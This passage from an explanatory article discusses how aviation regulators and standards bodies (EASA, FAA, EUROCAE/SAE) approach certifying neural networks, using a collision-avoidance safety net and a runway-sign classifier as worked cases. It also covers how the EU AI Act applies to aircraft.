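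LM-04 fits less well. The Safety Net meets it with a generalisation gap of zero because rounding leaves no new inputs. Using the same data for training and testing also departs from EASA's requirement for independent data sets, so an applicant would have to persuade EASA that independence serves no purpose when the test includes every possible input.

The objectives also refer to the trained model, while the guarantee covers the network combined with its table of exceptions. Without the table, the vertical system's networks give the wrong advisory at about 2 percent of grid points. LM-10 requires the applicant to "perform requirements-based verification" of the trained model. The researchers did this, and the model failed at those points. The table is a perfectly good solution for safety, but it gives no reason to trust the network itself.

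The split in Proposed Issue 03 raises a similar question. Christensen and colleagues expect the check to satisfy the objective of verifying the bound afterwards, but they consider the usual theory too loose for the earlier objective. An applicant might argue that no theory is needed because the corrections will remove every disagreement, whatever network training produces.

The system-level safety assessment has to cover everything outside this comparison. The researchers assume that both aircraft broadcast their positions by radio. If GPS interference causes the other aircraft to broadcast a wrong position, the Safety Net returns an advisory that is correct for the broadcast position but may be wrong for the real one. The researchers also assume that the two aircraft do not coordinate their manoeuvres, so the assessment has to cover the case where they turn towards each other. Finally, they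 assume that the pilot checks whether an advisory is safe to fly before following it, so the assessment has to cover a pilot who takes too long to decide.

A range check can easily detect states outside the grid, but another part of the aircraft then has to respond. In these simplified systems, the horizontal tables assume one fixed speed for both aircraft, so a strict range check would reject almost every real encounter. The tables also end at a distance of 56,000 feet, while the full standard requires surveillance out to about 85,000 feet. At the standard's highest closing speed, two aircraft would cover the difference in about 14 seconds.

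### Two networks that read runway signs

Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues instead used the existing rules. They designed a camera system that reads airport signs, as a research example rather than a product for approval. They started with Level D, which requires neither code coverage nor a trace from detailed requirements to code. Engineers test the system against its high-level requirements, and a neural network can pass such tests as well as any other program.

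*Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) raises the design to Level C with two dissimilar networks. Aviation's system design rules allow two independent components developed to Level D to support a Level C function together, because the function fails only if both components fail. The paper also adds checks on the training data that conventional software does not need.

This design avoids the coverage problem without solving it, and it depends on the two networks failing independently. A shared cause, such as faded paint on a sign, can make both fail together far more often than they would by chance. Using different network designs does not help if both networks were trained only on images of freshly painted signs.

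The same method does not work for a network at Level A, the highest level. A Level A function needs one component at Level A or two independent ones at Level B, and both levels require coverage measurements that are meaningless for a network. Christensen and colleagues likewise report that researchers have shown machine learning to be compatible with conventional methods only up to Level C, and only for selected applications.

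### A joint standard, and the American approach

Industry is writing its own standard to fill this gap. EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, and its American counterpart SAE are developing it together as ED-324 and ARP6983. EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists it as a draft, with publication planned for 31 December 2026.

The standard is meant for models that finish learning before they enter service. EUROCAE plans a separate analysis of reinforcement learning for June 2027, so the first edition will be of limited help to developers who train agents like those on the X-62A. Worked examples are due the same month, so early users will have to interpret the text without them for about six months. The standard is also not itself a rule, so regulators have to accept it as a way of meeting their requirements, as they have done with DO-178C.

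The FAA has not gone as far as EASA in writing its own objectives. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) proposes working within existing aviation rules, starting with applications where mistakes do little harm, and relying on industry standards where possible. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which changes while in use. A learned model can be approved once, while a learning one would need some form of continuous assurance.

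American researchers and regulators have also explored a more general alternative to DO-178C called the Overarching Properties. An applicant would have to show that the intended behaviour is right, that the system implements it, and that any additional behaviour does no unacceptable harm. These properties have the advantage of not referring to lines of code, but the third is especially hard to show for a network because nobody can list all the additional behaviour that training may have produced.

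The European and American approaches may converge. In June 2026, the FAA and EASA agreed to align their approval pathways for advanced technology and speed up the introduction of automated flight-deck systems (Ryan, 2026, *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*). They did not announce a common method for machine learning.

### How the EU AI Act reaches aircraft

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. These apply to aircraft indirectly, through Article 108, which requires the European Commission to take them into account when it adopts aviation rules on AI safety components (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 108*). NPA 2025-07 is EASA's response to that duty.

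The AI Act's article on aviation originally changed six articles of the EU's aviation regulation. An amending regulation of July 2026 widened it, and *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* lists seven more articles that it now changes. The European Union describes this as a technical correction and leaves aviation's existing approval and enforcement system in place. A manufacturer will therefore show EASA that its system meets the aviation rules, instead of going through a separate approval under the AI Act.

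The same regulation postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk AI in products to 2 August 2028. Those requirements will apply to aircraft software only once the aviation rules include them, so the 2028 date is not a deadline for it.

The phrase "taken into account" also leaves the Commission some freedom. The AI Act's requirement for human oversight is easy to apply to a system that advises a pilot, but it conflicts with a Level 3 system that nobody can override. The aviation rules will have to define what oversight means when no person is present during the flight.

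### Too loose, or out of reach?

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter limits. It told Halldale that AI should meet the same standards as any other aviation system, that people should remain the only decision-makers, and that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical work. Taken literally, the last condition would exclude almost every large neural network from such work, since no engineer can trace how the network turns its input into an output.

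The association has a point about critical functions. Most of EASA's objectives require an applicant to perform and document an activity. An applicant could cover every pair of conditions, pass every test and still have a network that fails to detect a runway when three conditions coincide. Christensen and colleagues argue that statistical testing alone cannot satisfy the objectives, because no finite set of tests covers a large input space.

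That argument also supports the opposite complaint, that the objectives are unachievable. If testing is not enough and verifiers cannot handle the whole operational design domain of a camera, a developer has no accepted way to show stability throughout it. EASA concedes in its comments that the bound it wants before testing is unattainable for large networks. Developers also improve networks by repeatedly changing the data and retraining, which fits poorly with a process in which one stage is supposed to finish before the next begins.

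Which complaint is right depends on the function. The objectives are achievable for a collision-avoidance table with a few inputs, as the Safety Net shows, although a compressed table may then do the same job without a network. No method available today can achieve them at Level A for a landing camera. At ten images a second, a network that is correct on 99.9 percent of images still gets 36 wrong an hour. The aircraft can combine many images and compare them with other instruments, but most of the evidence for a failure rate of one in a billion hours then has to come from parts other than the network.

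EASA's initial limit on criticality is reasonable because it lets developers gain experience where a mistake does less damage. The limit will be harder to maintain at Level 3. Pilots who receive a doubtful estimate from a Level 1 landing system can look out of the window and go around. If nobody is on board or watching remotely, the same network error is more dangerous, and the function may move up to a software level for which its developers have no accepted evidence.
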